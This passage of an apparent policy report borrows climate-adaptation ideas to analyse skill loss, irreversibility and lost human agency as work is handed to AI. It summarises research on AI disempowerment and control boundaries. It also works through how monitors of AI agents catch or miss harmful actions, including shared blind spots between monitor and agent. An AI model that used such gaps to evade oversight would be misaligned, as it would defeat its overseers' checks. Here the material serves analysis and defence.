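By year 5 the whole shortage is committed, although every senior post is still full. A count of seniors would show no problem for another five years, but the number of juniors would already be a quarter below normal. A ministry could report the commitment by scenario, as the IPCC does. The shortage peaks at 3.3% if hiring recovers in year 2 and at 16.7% if it recovers in year 10. The ministry should report separately what would happen if training schools closed in the meantime and hiring could not recover at all.

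The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on doubtful assumptions. A cut of half is much larger than the fall in young people's employment in exposed American occupations. The model also assumes that demand for seniors stays constant and that nobody joins from outside or leaves before retirement. If 2% of seniors left early each year, the shortage would be about 10.5% in year 15 and 6.4% in year 40, because the missing people would be a larger share of the younger seniors than of the older ones.

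If employers hired 150 beginners a year from year 5 to year 10, the shortage would still reach 8.3% in year 15 but would be gone by year 20. If they waited until year 15 to start, the shortage would last until year 30, and there would be fewer seniors to teach the larger intake. Keeping seniors at work for another two and a half years would eliminate the shortage in year 15 without any extra hiring, and so would retraining 250 people from a related profession, if they could learn the job in time.

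Better AI might make up for the shortage, but only while it is working. If it let each senior do 10% more work, 2,750 seniors would do as much as 3,025 did before. During an outage, they would again do the work of 2,750, just when the profession most needed people who could work without it. A law firm that needs more contracts drafted may therefore be fine, but a hospital that keeps senior nurses partly as a safeguard against software failure would still have too few.

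### Lock-in that people can undo

A shortage of experienced workers resembles sea-level rise in that part of the problem takes years to reverse, since nobody can gain ten years of experience in one year. But employers can delay retirements, retrain people or change the work, while no comparable decision would quickly cool the deep ocean. For institutions, it is usually useful to ask what a reversal would require.

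Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how that cost grows. Once an AI system is part of an organisation's daily work, managers redesign other processes around it, cut staff and let the procedures for unusual cases lapse. Shu and Wei represent the value of giving work to a system as

U = q/c + ηm

where q is quality, c is cost, m is how well the rest of the organisation fits the system, and η is the weight of that fit. Each year m grows in proportion to the share of the work the system does.

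This produces a kind of hysteresis. Suppose staff and software both start with q/c close to 1, and the software gets all the work because it is very slightly better. If the fit then adds 0.05 a year to the software's value, after ten years the staff would have to offer about 50% better value than they did at the start to win the work back, even though they lost it over a tiny difference.

The model probably overstates the lock-in. In Shu and Wei's formula, m can only grow, so a hospital that abandoned a system would remain adapted to it for ever, but real organisations can redesign their work again. Shu and Wei acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the model, so the 5% a year in the example could be far too high or too low.

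They propose to define safety as control over irreversibility. By their definition, an irreversible decision is one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Examples include using military force and shutting down critical infrastructure. They argue that even rare errors matter if AI systems take enough actions. If each action has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and N actions are independent, the probability of at least one such loss is

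1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at one in a million and a million actions, this is 63%.

Shu and Wei would therefore set three boundaries: AI systems should have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, and no power to expand their own authority faster than a slow, externally approved rate. They present a theorem that human institutions stay in control if all three boundaries hold. The proof is weaker than it looks because authority that grows slowly can still become large. The theorem also requires the boundaries to hold at all times, but Shu and Wei expect competition to weaken them.

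A more basic difficulty is that gradual harm can build up from decisions that are each reversible. A firm that hires 50 beginners instead of 100 can hire 100 again next year, so no one would classify its decision as irreversible. But if every firm does the same for five years, the profession will be short of senior staff for decades. A rule applied to one decision at a time would allow all of them, so someone would also have to estimate how hard it would be to reverse them together.

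The boundaries still make sense for decisions that are individually dangerous. Requiring a human signature before a missile launch is much easier than proving that the software recommending the launch will never be wrong. The signature helps only if the signer has the time and knowledge to refuse.

### Can anyone show that a loss is permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a much stricter standard for the worst outcome, defining humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the future of civilisation *and* has no realistic means of restoring it. People could avoid this without supervising every machine, as long as their institutions could still challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI.

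How much influence people have now is different from the probability that they will avoid a permanent loss. A government that has handed its tax system to AI may have little influence over the system this year and still be able to take it back. People may also have considerable influence today while the institutions they would need to defend it are closing.

Sienicki and Sienicki also divide the total risk according to whether a catastrophe occurs:

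P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E is a permanent existential outcome and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Gradual disempowerment can fall entirely in the last term, so an analyst who lists only catastrophes is in effect assuming that this term is zero.

Under their standard, not every case of dependence counts as a disaster, but it is very hard to show in advance that a case meets it. They point out that a civilisation's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will, and the same applies to lost influence. If the people in a society have a 2% chance each year of regaining control, they will almost certainly succeed eventually, but there is a 36% chance that they will fail for 50 years in a row. An observer would need to see about 150 years without a recovery to reject a yearly chance of 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

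Waiting therefore cannot test whether a change is irreversible. The alternative is to explain why recovery is impossible, as glaciologists do when they use bedrock shape, ice flow and evidence from past warm periods to argue that the ice in a basin will not regrow. For a society, someone would have to list every possible means of recovery, including elections, courts, strikes, rival suppliers and switching the systems off, and show that none of them will work. Nobody could be sure that the list was complete, because societies can change in ways that few people foresee. In 1985, for example, few people expected the Soviet Union to dissolve within seven years.

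A claim of irreversibility is much easier to test if it specifies a timescale, as the IPCC's definition does. The yearly retraining exercise for hospitals tests whether nurses can return to unaided triage within 30 days. If the time they need rises from two weeks to six months, reversal is becoming harder, even if it never becomes impossible. Such an exercise can show whether particular means of recovery still work, but not whether a whole society could recover its influence, because no one can rehearse that safely.

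If people wait for proof that a loss is permanent before acting, they will act too late. But if they are told too early that they have lost their influence for good, they may stop using the means they still have to regain it. Ice sheets do not pose this second risk, because they melt at the same rate whatever people believe about them.

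## Soft and hard limits to adaptation

Some sea level rise is now unavoidable, but people can still reduce the harm it does, for example by building sea walls or moving inland. Climate scientists call this *adaptation*. It has limits, and money and effort can overcome only some of them.

### When a risk becomes intolerable

*Limits to adaptation* (Dow, Berkhout and Preston, 2013) defined these limits in terms of risk. People accept some risks without acting on them, and tolerate others as long as they can keep them within reasonable bounds. A risk becomes intolerable when no practicable or affordable action would keep it within those bounds.

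In its sixth assessment, the IPCC says that an actor, such as a household or a town, reaches an adaptation limit when no adaptive action can protect its objectives from intolerable risk. The limit is *soft* if suitable actions may exist but are not currently available, and *hard* if none are possible.

In symbols, let x be the severity of the hazard, R(a, x) the risk that remains after action a, and R* the highest risk the actor will tolerate. The actor has reached a limit when

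min R(a, x) > R*

where the minimum covers every action available now. The limit is soft if some action that is not yet available would bring the risk back down to R*.

According to the IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the same assessment, a community that abandons or changes its objective has reached a limit to adaptation. For example, if a village aimed to stay where it was but has to move inland, adaptation has failed even if its residents are safe.

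A limit also differs from a *constraint*, such as a shortage of money, which makes adaptation harder without necessarily making the risk intolerable. But the IPCC notes that policymakers in the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean treat constraints and soft limits as the same thing.

### Farmers, corals and islands

In Bangladesh, where rivers are eroding farmland, wealthier households change their planting times or grow different crops. Small and landless households often cannot get the credit to do this. They turn to gardening and keeping animals but do not earn enough from it, so they are more likely to look for other work or leave. They have reached a limit that their wealthier neighbours have not, and it is a soft limit because the methods exist and a loan could pay for them.

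Credit can help farmers buy irrigation equipment that saves water, but the equipment still needs some water to work. In Nepal's mountain farming communities, more than 70% of the springs people used had less water than before, and about 12% had dried up within a decade.

Warm-water corals are the standard example of a hard limit. The IPCC has high confidence that restoring and managing reefs will no longer be effective beyond 2°C of warming, and medium confidence that hardier corals and shading will stop being effective beyond 3°C. The limit depends on which techniques the assessors count, and a new technique could raise it further. But some reefs had already reached or passed a hard limit by the time of the assessment, when the planet was about 1.1°C warmer than in 1850–1900. A family that fishes on a dying reef may still be able to find other work, so the family's limit can be soft.

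It is less clear whether fresh water on small islands has a hard limit. The IPCC chapter lists one, because drought, lower rainfall and rising seas would leave an island's own water supply unable to recover. It dates the limit to 2060 with intermediate emissions, 2040 with very high emissions, and 2030 if ice sheets collapse as well. The assessment's summary calls this only a "potential" hard limit above 1.5°C, with medium confidence.

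An island's loss of fresh water can reasonably be called a hard or a soft limit, depending on the objective. If islanders want to live on their own rain and groundwater, the limit is hard, because no amount of money will help once these fail. The limit is soft if they want safe water from any source, since they can import it or desalinate seawater for as long as somebody pays.

A soft limit can also become hard if nobody addresses it in time. On Boigu Island in Australia, the seawall and drains do not keep out the highest tides, so residents have raised their houses. Salt water still stands for long periods after floods, damaging infrastructure and soil. The island has little higher ground, and the community lacks the money and specialists for better defences. Outside help could overcome this limit for now, but without it, continued sea-level rise could make the area uninhabitable. Residents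 might then have to seek a livelihood elsewhere, which many resist because of their attachment to the island.

### How sure the assessors are

The IPCC's assessors weigh the evidence for each finding and how well it agrees, then rate their confidence on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They have high confidence that some people have reached soft limits and that some ecosystems have reached hard ones. They have only medium confidence about which people have reached soft limits, such as households on low-lying coasts in Australasia and small islands, and smallholders on four continents. The general claim is easier to support because it holds if any one of these examples is right.

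For human systems, the assessors drew on 1,682 publications about adaptation. They rated the evidence for a region or sector as high if more than 40% of its publications had information on limits, and low if fewer than 20% did. These percentages measure how often researchers write about limits, which may differ from how often people reach them. Much of the literature describes constraints that might lead to a limit, with little information on how much warming or poverty would cause one. The evidence that people are struggling to adapt is therefore much better than the evidence about where their limits lie.

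### Who may declare a limit

Hulme, Adger and colleagues (2007), in *Limits and barriers to adaptation*, accept that ecosystems have thresholds beyond which change is irreversible. But they argue that whether such a threshold limits adaptation depends on what people want to protect, which differs from person to person. Many obstacles within a society, such as a culture of denying risk, are barriers it could in principle remove. But each place and way of life is unique, so a lost one cannot be replaced. Officials who undervalue what was lost may not notice that the people who lost it have passed a limit.

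The flood formula derived earlier shows how much a village's tolerance for floods affects its limit to adaptation. Suppose the sea tops the village's wall once in 50 years, and the scale s of its yearly maximum water levels is 0.1 m. If the villagers will tolerate one flood every ten years, they reach their limit when floods become five times as frequent, after a rise of 0.1 × ln 5 m, or 16 cm. If they will tolerate one every five years, the limit is 0.1 × ln 10 m, or 23 cm. At the recent rate of 4.77 mm a year, the sea takes about 15 years to rise the extra 7 cm.

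In a seminar paper for PERN, a research network on population and the environment, Dow and Berkhout accept Adger's description of limits to adaptation as "mutable, subjective, and socially-constructed". The IPCC also calls them socially constructed. The remaining dispute is over who decides what counts as a limit.

Governments have a financial interest in whether a limit is declared, since they may avoid paying for a wall by declaring one early or avoid compensating people by denying one. In Botswana, the government decided to move hundreds of people permanently from a flooded area to dry land nearby. Some residents moved for good, but others left only temporarily, against the government's instructions. Those who returned seem to have disagreed with officials about which risks were intolerable.

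Engineers can estimate how much risk would remain after each action, but that does not entitle them to decide how much risk residents should tolerate. Residents have the best claim to decide that because they live with the risk, although they cannot oblige taxpayers elsewhere to fund a wall at any price. Hulme and colleagues favour small-scale, local decisions and warn that powerful groups can take control of the process. People's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the risk they tolerate, since a poor family may stay on a flooded coast only because it cannot afford to leave.

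### Measuring a society's capacity to deal with AI

Some AI researchers now argue for adaptation too. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that removing harmful capabilities from AI systems will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards. They therefore want societies to also prepare for such systems. Their framework traces, step by step, how AI leads to a harm and sorts the interventions that could reduce it. For instance, they recommend AI-based defences against cyberattacks.

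*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well prepared a country is. It borrows three concepts from research on resilience and gives indicators for two kinds of attack that AI could make easier.

| Concept | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability:** background conditions that make a society easier to harm | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health; hospital beds; presence of extremist groups |
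| **Coping capacity:** resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Incident response; number of security specialists; how widely people install software patches | Emergency plans; trained responders; stocks of medicines |
| **Adaptive capacity:** measures that reduce risk over the medium to long term | Training of future specialists; security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning |

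Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data, and some indicators of the same thing conflicted. One international index ranked the capacity of Australia's health system fifth in the world, but the country had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. Another index placed Australia in the top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

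They did not calculate an overall score, and concluded that without a baseline they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough. In the IPCC's terms, they had no R*. Indicators can show whether a country has more or fewer specialists than before, but locating a limit also requires deciding how much risk is tolerable.

The prototype deals with attacks, so it does not measure a society's ability to withstand gradual harm. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI, but decided the definitions were still too undeveloped. They suggest that later versions could cover chronic over-reliance on AI and the loss of cognitive skills.

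*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Four of its 16 indicators cover vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without approval. Another four cover coping capacity, such as the means to halt an agent and log its actions. The other eight cover adaptive capacity and include outside testing and public incident reporting.

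Simons and colleagues then searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant excerpts. The documents had good coverage of security products, tests of what agents can do, and controls on agents' identities and permissions, but much less of emergency shutdowns, incident reports and compensation for people harmed by agents. Simons and colleagues observe that coverage was strongest where resilience fitted the company's product strategy.

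The number of excerpts is a poor guide to what a company has promised. Risk thresholds have the most excerpts, 25, but the documents do not rule out deploying a model in the "critical" risk class, which would only face further review. Another 15 excerpts concern correcting errors, mostly by fixing security problems rather than compensating anyone. Simons and colleagues also describe Microsoft's profile as dominated by adaptive capacity, but this is partly because half of their indicators measure it.

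The exercise shows that researchers can apply the indicators to a company's public statements. It does not test whether Microsoft does what it says. It also does not test whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents, which Simons and colleagues propose as future work.

### Slow institutions and slow readers

None of these works sorts the limits that AI might expose into soft and hard, but the IPCC's definitions can be applied to them. Courts, regulators and schools mostly face soft limits. If AI made legal claims so easy to draft that a court able to decide 1,000 cases a year received 1,200, its backlog would grow by 1,000 cases in five years, and a new case would wait a year longer. Hiring a fifth more judges at the start would prevent this. Regulators can likewise hire engineers if they have the budget, and schools can change their exams and retrain teachers.

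These remedies take time, and some delays serve a purpose. A defendant needs time to prepare, and a child needs years to learn to reason well. If AI changes faster than a school can respond, the limit may be soft for the school, which can adapt later, but hard for the pupils who leave before it does.

How fast people can read and decide is a better candidate for a hard limit. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 90,000 words, so a company whose agents write nine million words a day needs 100 reviewers to read it all. Hiring them is expensive but possible, so that limit is soft. But if a system has to respond to an attack within two seconds, a reviewer has time to read about eight words, and hiring more reviewers doesn't give any of them longer to decide.

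Some work is also hard to divide. One person would need 67 hours to read a million words of software code. A hundred people could split the code and finish in 40 minutes, but each would have read only one part and wouldn't know whether a line in it disabled a safeguard in another.

Even when people cannot work faster, they can often slow the system down, because somebody chose how fast it should act. A bank could wait an hour before sending any payment its AI approves, and a regulator could require all banks to do the same so that none lost customers by waiting. The limit is hard only where the delay would cause intolerable harm, as it might in missile defense.

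### Using AI to check AI

AI can also do much of the reading. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its staff can check 200 before they take effect. If the staff choose at random, they catch one harmful action every five days on average. Suppose instead that a monitoring system flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1.9% of the harmless ones. The staff then have 199 flagged actions to check, nine of them harmful. They catch 45 times as many harmful actions as before, so the monitor has moved the limit.

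Checking the monitor is much harder for people. Each day it misses one harmful action among the roughly 9,800 it does not flag. Staff who also read 20 of those a day would find a harmful one about every 490 days, so they could easily fail to notice if the monitor got worse. They could test it sooner by planting harmful actions of their own, provided these were as hard to spot as real ones. If the monitor and the agents use the same underlying model, they may also share blind spots.

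The company may respond to the monitor by giving its agents more to do. If they took ten times as many actions, 100 a day would be harmful and the monitor would flag nearly 2,000. The same staff could check a tenth of the flagged actions and would catch about nine harmful ones. If the company let the unchecked actions proceed, 91 harmful actions a day would get through, compared with about ten before it had a monitor. Blocking every unchecked flagged action would bring the number back to ten but also hold up about 1,700 harmless actions a day.

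Seawalls can have a similar effect. The IPCC has high confidence that they protect people in the short term but can increase exposure in the long term unless they are part of a long-term plan.

Microsoft's AI agents investigate 75% of incoming incidents in its internal security system without human help, according to a company document that Simons and colleagues examined. If people handle the other 25% and each incident takes the same effort, a failure of the agents would quadruple the human workload. Analysts who see only the ambiguous cases may also lose practice with ordinary ones.

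A company that wants a person to understand and approve every action cannot achieve this with a monitor. If it settles for a monitor that lets few harmful actions through, it has changed its objective and, by the IPCC's definition, reached a limit. The new objective may be reasonable, but the people whom a missed action would harm have a claim to help decide how many misses are tolerable.

The company could avoid keeping a large reserve of reviewers by stopping its agents whenever the monitor fails. That is easy if the agents write advertisements, but a hospital cannot stop treating patients, so it would still need enough staff who can do the checking themselves.

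## Non-economic loss and the value of human agency

A person can lose control over part of their life without losing money or being physically harmed. Climate negotiators call comparable losses, such as the loss of a sacred glacier or a home island, *non-economic loss*. The methods they use to assess these losses all have serious flaws, but AI researchers could use most of them to assess a loss of human agency.

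### Eight kinds of loss

In 2012, governments asked the secretariat of the UN climate convention for a technical paper on the subject, which it published the following year. According to the secretariat's summary, the UNFCCC's *Non-economic losses in the context of the work programme*, economic losses are losses of things that people commonly trade in markets, and non-economic losses are all the rest. The background study, by Fankhauser, Dietz and Gradwell (2014), in *Non-economic losses in the context of the UNFCCC work programme*, sorts eight types by where the loss falls:

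- **Individuals:** life, health and human mobility, which mainly concerns people who have to leave their homes
- **Society:** territory, cultural heritage, and local or indigenous knowledge
- **Environment:** biodiversity, and ecosystem services such as the protection a reef gives to a coast

One change can cause both economic and non-economic loss. When salt ruins a field, the farmer loses a crop that had a price, and the community may lose its knowledge of how to look after that land. The Scottish Government's *Climate loss and damage* points out that people who live through such changes seldom, if ever, divide them into economic and non-economic.

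Schäfer and colleagues found that slow-onset processes cause more kinds of non-economic loss than of economic loss. That count doesn't show whether the non-economic losses are larger.

### No price and no common unit

Some things have no market price even though people would trade them for money. Quiet, for example, is not sold directly, but buyers pay more for houses on quiet streets, and economists can infer a price for quiet from the difference.

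Other losses are harder to express in money. On Mount Ausangate in Peru, Quechua pilgrims used to collect blocks of glacier ice they believed could heal. Carbon Brief reported in 2022 that the glacier's retreat had ended the practice. A pilgrim might reasonably say that no sum of money is equivalent to the lost practice because the two are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures both.

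Fankhauser and colleagues call such values "incomparable". In the German Development Institute's *Addressing non-economic loss and damage in the context of climate change* (2016), Serdeczny, Waters and Chan object that this confuses lacking a common unit with being impossible to compare. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people can rank things without a common unit. A parent knows that a child matters more than a beach holiday without being able to say how many holidays the child is worth. But things can only be compared in some particular respect. The loss of a tradition and damage to a bridge may be comparable in their effect on a community's life, even if not in their effect on GDP.

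Refusing to price a loss does not keep it out of a decision. If a project brings benefits B, costs C and causes a non-economic loss N, its net benefit is

B − C − N

An official who leaves out non-economic loss because nobody could measure it will approve a project whenever its benefits exceed its other costs, as if the non-economic loss were zero.

One remedy is to calculate the *switching value*, the size of N at which the decision would change. If the project's benefits exceed its costs by $2 million, the official need only judge whether the loss of a burial ground could be worth more than that. Another remedy is to look beyond cost-benefit analysis. Serdeczny and colleagues reject the idea that officials must either monetise a loss or ignore it. Planners who know that residents value the layout of their old village can help them rebuild it elsewhere without putting a dollar value on it.

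### More than a thousand accounts

In *One thousand ways to experience loss* (2019), Tschakert, Ellis and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of how people around the world describe such losses. They listed personal and cultural values that climate change threatens and looked for peer-reviewed case studies of harm to them. After screening the studies for quality, detail and scope, they kept 106, which covered nearly 50 countries, according to a summary on the science blog oceanbites, *One thousand ways to experience climate loss* (2019). They sorted the accounts by the value affected, the setting and the degree of harm, which could be an anticipated risk, reversible damage or irreversible loss.

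The reviewed studies contained more than a thousand experiences of harm, and the same hazard affected people in very different ways. One of the review's 17 categories, "self-determination and influence", is close to agency.

Tschakert and colleagues found loss of identity in 58% of the case studies they reviewed from high-income countries and in none from low-income countries. They conclude that research underrepresents intangible harm among the poorest people, which is much more plausible than poor people not experiencing loss of identity. Studies in poorer countries concentrated on health, survival and earning a living. Because case studies are not a random sample, the review shows how varied these losses are but not how common.

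Research on AI could easily repeat the mistake. If researchers ask office workers about their autonomy but ask benefit claimants only about late payments, they will find a loss of autonomy only among office workers, even if claimants have lost it too.

### What each method leaves out

Economists have two main ways to price something that has no market. They can infer a price from what people do, such as how much more they pay for houses on quiet streets, or ask people what they would pay. Both methods give a value in money, which is easy to compare with costs, but that value depends on people's income. If 10,000 people each accept $100 to run a one-in-10,000 risk of death, one of them will die on average and the group will have received $1 million, so economists put the value of a "statistical life" at $1 million. If poorer people accept $5 for the same risk, the value is $50,000, though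 few people would conclude that a poor person's death matters a twentieth as much.

Physical and health indicators avoid this problem. A ministry can count deaths, displaced people or square kilometres of dead reef. Health agencies add up *disability-adjusted life years*, in which a death 30 years before the expected age counts as 30 years, and ten years with an illness weighted at 0.2 count as two. These figures are often more reliable than a price. The area of reef lost, for example, is much more certain than its value, because estimates of the benefits from a square kilometre of healthy reef in South Asia range from $23,100 to $270,000, depending on the reef. But a count of displaced people does not describe what they lost.

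In *multi-criteria analysis*, a group chooses criteria, scores each option against them and weights the scores. Zambia used this method to rank 39 ways of adapting to climate change, scoring each from 1 to 9 on 14 indicators. The method can include things nobody has priced, but the ranking may depend heavily on who sets the weights.

Testimony gives the fullest account of what mattered to people. A 2005 flood in the English city of Carlisle kept one woman out of her home for a year. She described imagining that she would have to carry her belongings somewhere different every night because nobody would take her in. A table of damaged houses would not record that fear. But testimony is hard to combine into a total, and some people never get the chance to give it.

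Non-economic loss may also carry less weight in court. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a judge rejected Alaska Natives' claims for lost culture because he considered culture too deeply embedded in the mind and heart for the environment to affect it. Yet in 1993 the US government's ocean agency endorsed using surveys to put a price on the spill's environmental damage.

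Newer approaches try to combine these methods. *Climate Loss Index (CLiX)* sets out five stages, in which researchers and the community study the local conditions, sort the losses, trace how they interact, identify who suffers most and plan a response. Serdeczny and colleagues propose that governments agree on rules for assessing losses instead of a fixed list of what counts, since a list would favour the cultures of those who wrote it. Rules would be harder than a list to build into a database such as DELTA Resilience, which is meant to cover losses to ecosystems, because a database needs the same fields everywhere.

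### One village, two methods

The choice of method can change the decision. In an invented example, the sea threatens a village of 200 households, each with an income of $1,000 a year. A higher wall would cost the government $100,000 a year more than moving everyone inland.

Suppose 200 households are surveyed and say they would pay an average of $50 a year to stay. The total is $10,000 a year, so the government should move them. If they are instead asked how much compensation they would need to leave willingly, 180 households name an average of $2,000 a year, or $360,000 in total, and the government should build the wall. The other 20 refuse any sum, and leaving them out of the total counts their loss as zero.

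The switching value is $500 per household, or half its income. The villagers could hardly offer that much however strongly they felt, so their answers to the first survey had almost no chance of changing the decision. Asking what people would pay to stay assumes that they have no right to stay. Asking what they would accept to leave assumes that they do, and a survey can't settle which assumption is correct.

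The government could instead score the options from 0 to 10, including a third that neither survey covered.

| Criterion | Officials' weight | Residents' weight | Stay behind a higher wall | Move to a site officials choose | Move to a site residents choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from floods | 50% | 20% | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Income | 30% | 20% | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ties to the place | 10% | 30% | 9 | 2 | 4 |
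| Say in the decision | 10% | 30% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total, officials' weights** | | | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| **Total, residents' weights** | | | 7.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Officials and residents disagree about the best option, but both give second place to a site chosen by residents, which scores close to the top option on the officials' weights. The scores therefore suggest a compromise that a price would not have revealed. However, a high safety score can also make up for low scores on almost anything else. On the officials' weights, the site that officials choose wins even though residents have almost no say in it.

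Canadian officials moved the Grassy Narrows Ojibwa of western Ontario from their homeland to give them better government services. Social ties broke down afterwards, and alcohol abuse, suicide and violence became rampant. The move was not the only cause, because mercury pollution of the local river also did great harm in the same period. In an assessment that measured only government services, the move would still have counted as an improvement.

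### Four parts of agency

The literature on non-economic loss already discusses agency. Fankhauser and colleagues describe it as the ability to control one's location and livelihood, and list it among the things people lose when they have to flee. Serdeczny and colleagues define it more broadly, as the capability to engage meaningfully with the world and to change it. Agency is not easy to measure under either definition, and neither was written with AI in mind.

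For AI delegation, it helps to divide agency into four observable parts. This division is specific to this report, and none of the works discussed here proposes it.

- **Options:** can people choose between real alternatives, including one without AI?
- **Understanding:** do they know what was decided about them, and why?
- **Ability to contest:** can they get a wrong decision changed?
- **Ability to resume:** can people take the task back and do it acceptably?

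Agency differs from income. Under the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could grow richer while having less and less say. Agency also differs from wellbeing, because a person may be content with decisions they cannot influence, or miserable after a choice that was entirely their own.

In a hypothetical example, a city hands decisions on social housing to an AI system in 2028. The city receives 10,000 applications a year, and auditors re-examine a random sample of cases to find wrong refusals.

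| | 2027 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per application | $200 | $60 |
| Satisfied applicants | 55% | 70% |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 300 |
| **Options:** applicants who can choose a human caseworker | 100% | 10% |
| **Understanding:** refused applicants who can give the main reason | 60% | 35% |
| **Contest:** wrong refusals the city corrects within three months | 40% | 25% |
| **Resume:** days staff would need to take over the work | 0 | 90 |

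The city is making better decisions. After corrections, 225 people remain wrongly refused in 2032, down from 300 in 2027. But each person wrongly refused is less likely to get the decision changed, and the city is less able to manage without the system. A satisfaction survey and the budget would both have shown only an improvement.

The indicators also have weaknesses. Ten housing websites that all use the same model give an applicant fewer than ten real options. An applicant may accurately repeat the official explanation for a refusal even when it isn't the true reason. Auditors could check the explanation by changing the factor it cites in a test application and seeing whether the decision changes.

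### Losses outside the company's accounts

A housing applicant may deal with several AI systems at once. The city's agent might negotiate with agents that belong to landlords and a credit agency. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report they prepared for the Australian government in August, examine what happens when agents interact in this way. They distinguish three tiers:

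- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs all the agents.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure where no central authority governs them.

As a system moves down this list, the organisation that deployed any one agent has less control over the system. Interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation could have prevented. Reid and colleagues therefore try to identify who can act on each risk, and point out risks that nobody can act on.

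Lost agency could well be one of these. The city, the landlord and the credit agency might each show that its own agent followed its rules, while nobody could explain the refusal to the applicant. A landlord's risk assessment will include a data breach or a lawsuit, because the landlord would pay for it. An applicant's lost chance to contest a refusal costs the landlord nothing unless a court or regulator intervenes, so judging by how companies assess risk, it will probably get little weight. Reid and colleagues concentrate on how agents deal with one another and treat agents' dealings with people as secondary.

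A regulator could require every organisation in the chain to name someone with authority to reopen a decision. This would be fairly simple under federated governance, where the organisations already share rules, but much harder in an open environment, where some of them may be unknown.

### If people choose to delegate

People often delegate because it frees them. Someone who lets software fill in a tax return gains an evening, and someone who could never have written a legal letter can use AI to fight an eviction, which increases their ability to contest a decision. The four indicators can record such gains, as any sound measure of agency must.

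Voluntary choices can take options away from other people. Suppose 95% of housing applicants prefer the AI system, and the city closes its caseworkers' desk because so few people use it. The remaining 500 applicants a year lose access to a caseworker against their will, although nobody voted to abolish the desk. Their loss may be small compared with everyone else's gain.

The literature on displacement contains a similar distinction. Fankhauser and colleagues note that people tend to regard voluntary migration as adaptation, while displacement is clearly a loss. They also point to trapped populations, people who may be suffering losses where they are but cannot migrate because their mobility is restricted. A count of migrants would miss them. Similarly, a high rate of AI use does not show whether people chose it or had no alternative.

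### If people stop caring

After 20 years, few people may still miss the caseworkers. A survey taken then would measure almost no loss, and a critic could say that result was correct. Values do change, and people have no duty to miss an old way of filling in forms.

But people may also not value something because they have never had it. A child who grows up inland cannot easily say what life on the island was worth. Surveying people before the change would preserve the earlier judgement, but if officials relied only on those surveys, earlier views would always override later ones.

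It would be better to ask people who have used both the AI and a caseworker. The city could assign caseworkers to a random group of repeat applicants and then ask which they would choose next time. If nearly all of them preferred the AI, the city would have good reason to consider the loss of the caseworker option minor. It should still care whether staff could take the work back, because an outage does harm whether or not anyone misses the old system.

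### If a price becomes permission

The AI system saves the city $140 per application, or $1.4 million a year. Ignoring the reduction in wrong refusals, $140 is also the switching value, so the change is worthwhile if the lost agency is worth less than that to each applicant. A city that knows this figure might decide to abolish appeals and send everyone a cheque for $150.

Many people would find that offensive for the same reason they would refuse to sell a shrine. Pasang Sherpa, an anthropologist from Nepal's Khumbu Sherpa community, told Carbon Brief that there is no way to compensate for the loss of a sacred site, and that the community should decide what counts as fair monetary compensation. The two statements are consistent. Putting a price on a loss permits it only where no rule forbids it, so courts can award money for a lost leg without letting anyone buy the right to cut one off.

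The city could therefore set a minimum before it considers the savings, such as correcting at least half of all wrong refusals within three months. The AI system fails this test, but so did the caseworkers in 2027, when the city corrected only 40%. A minimum is useful partly because setting one does not require assuming that people had enough agency before AI arrived. *A science of loss* similarly recommends that climate research prioritize identifying which losses would be intolerable, and for whom, over predicting where and when they will occur.

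Above the minimum, the city could publish the four indicators next to the savings instead of combining them all into one total. The UNFCCC summary also recommends several measures of non-economic loss over a single total. The council would still have to choose. If it gives up $1.4 million a year to keep its caseworkers, it has in effect valued them at $140 or more per applicant, and Fankhauser and colleagues warn that decision-makers who weigh such things without formal tools may be inconsistent or biased. But voters can see what the council gave up and disagree with its choice, which they can't do if an analyst has already put a value on the loss and included it in a total.

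## Planetary boundaries and the idea of a safe limit on delegation

A rule that a city must correct at least half of its wrong refusals covers a single service. Deciding how much a whole society can safely hand over to AI is much harder. Earth scientists have tried to set similarly broad limits on environmental change. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) identified nine processes that help keep conditions on Earth stable and proposed numerical limits for seven of them.

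### From a process to a boundary

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a process, such as climate change or the loss of species.
2. Choose a *control variable*, a measurable quantity that tracks the process.
3. Estimate the *zone of uncertainty*, the range of values in which dangerous change might begin.
4. Put the *planetary boundary* at the cautious end of that zone.

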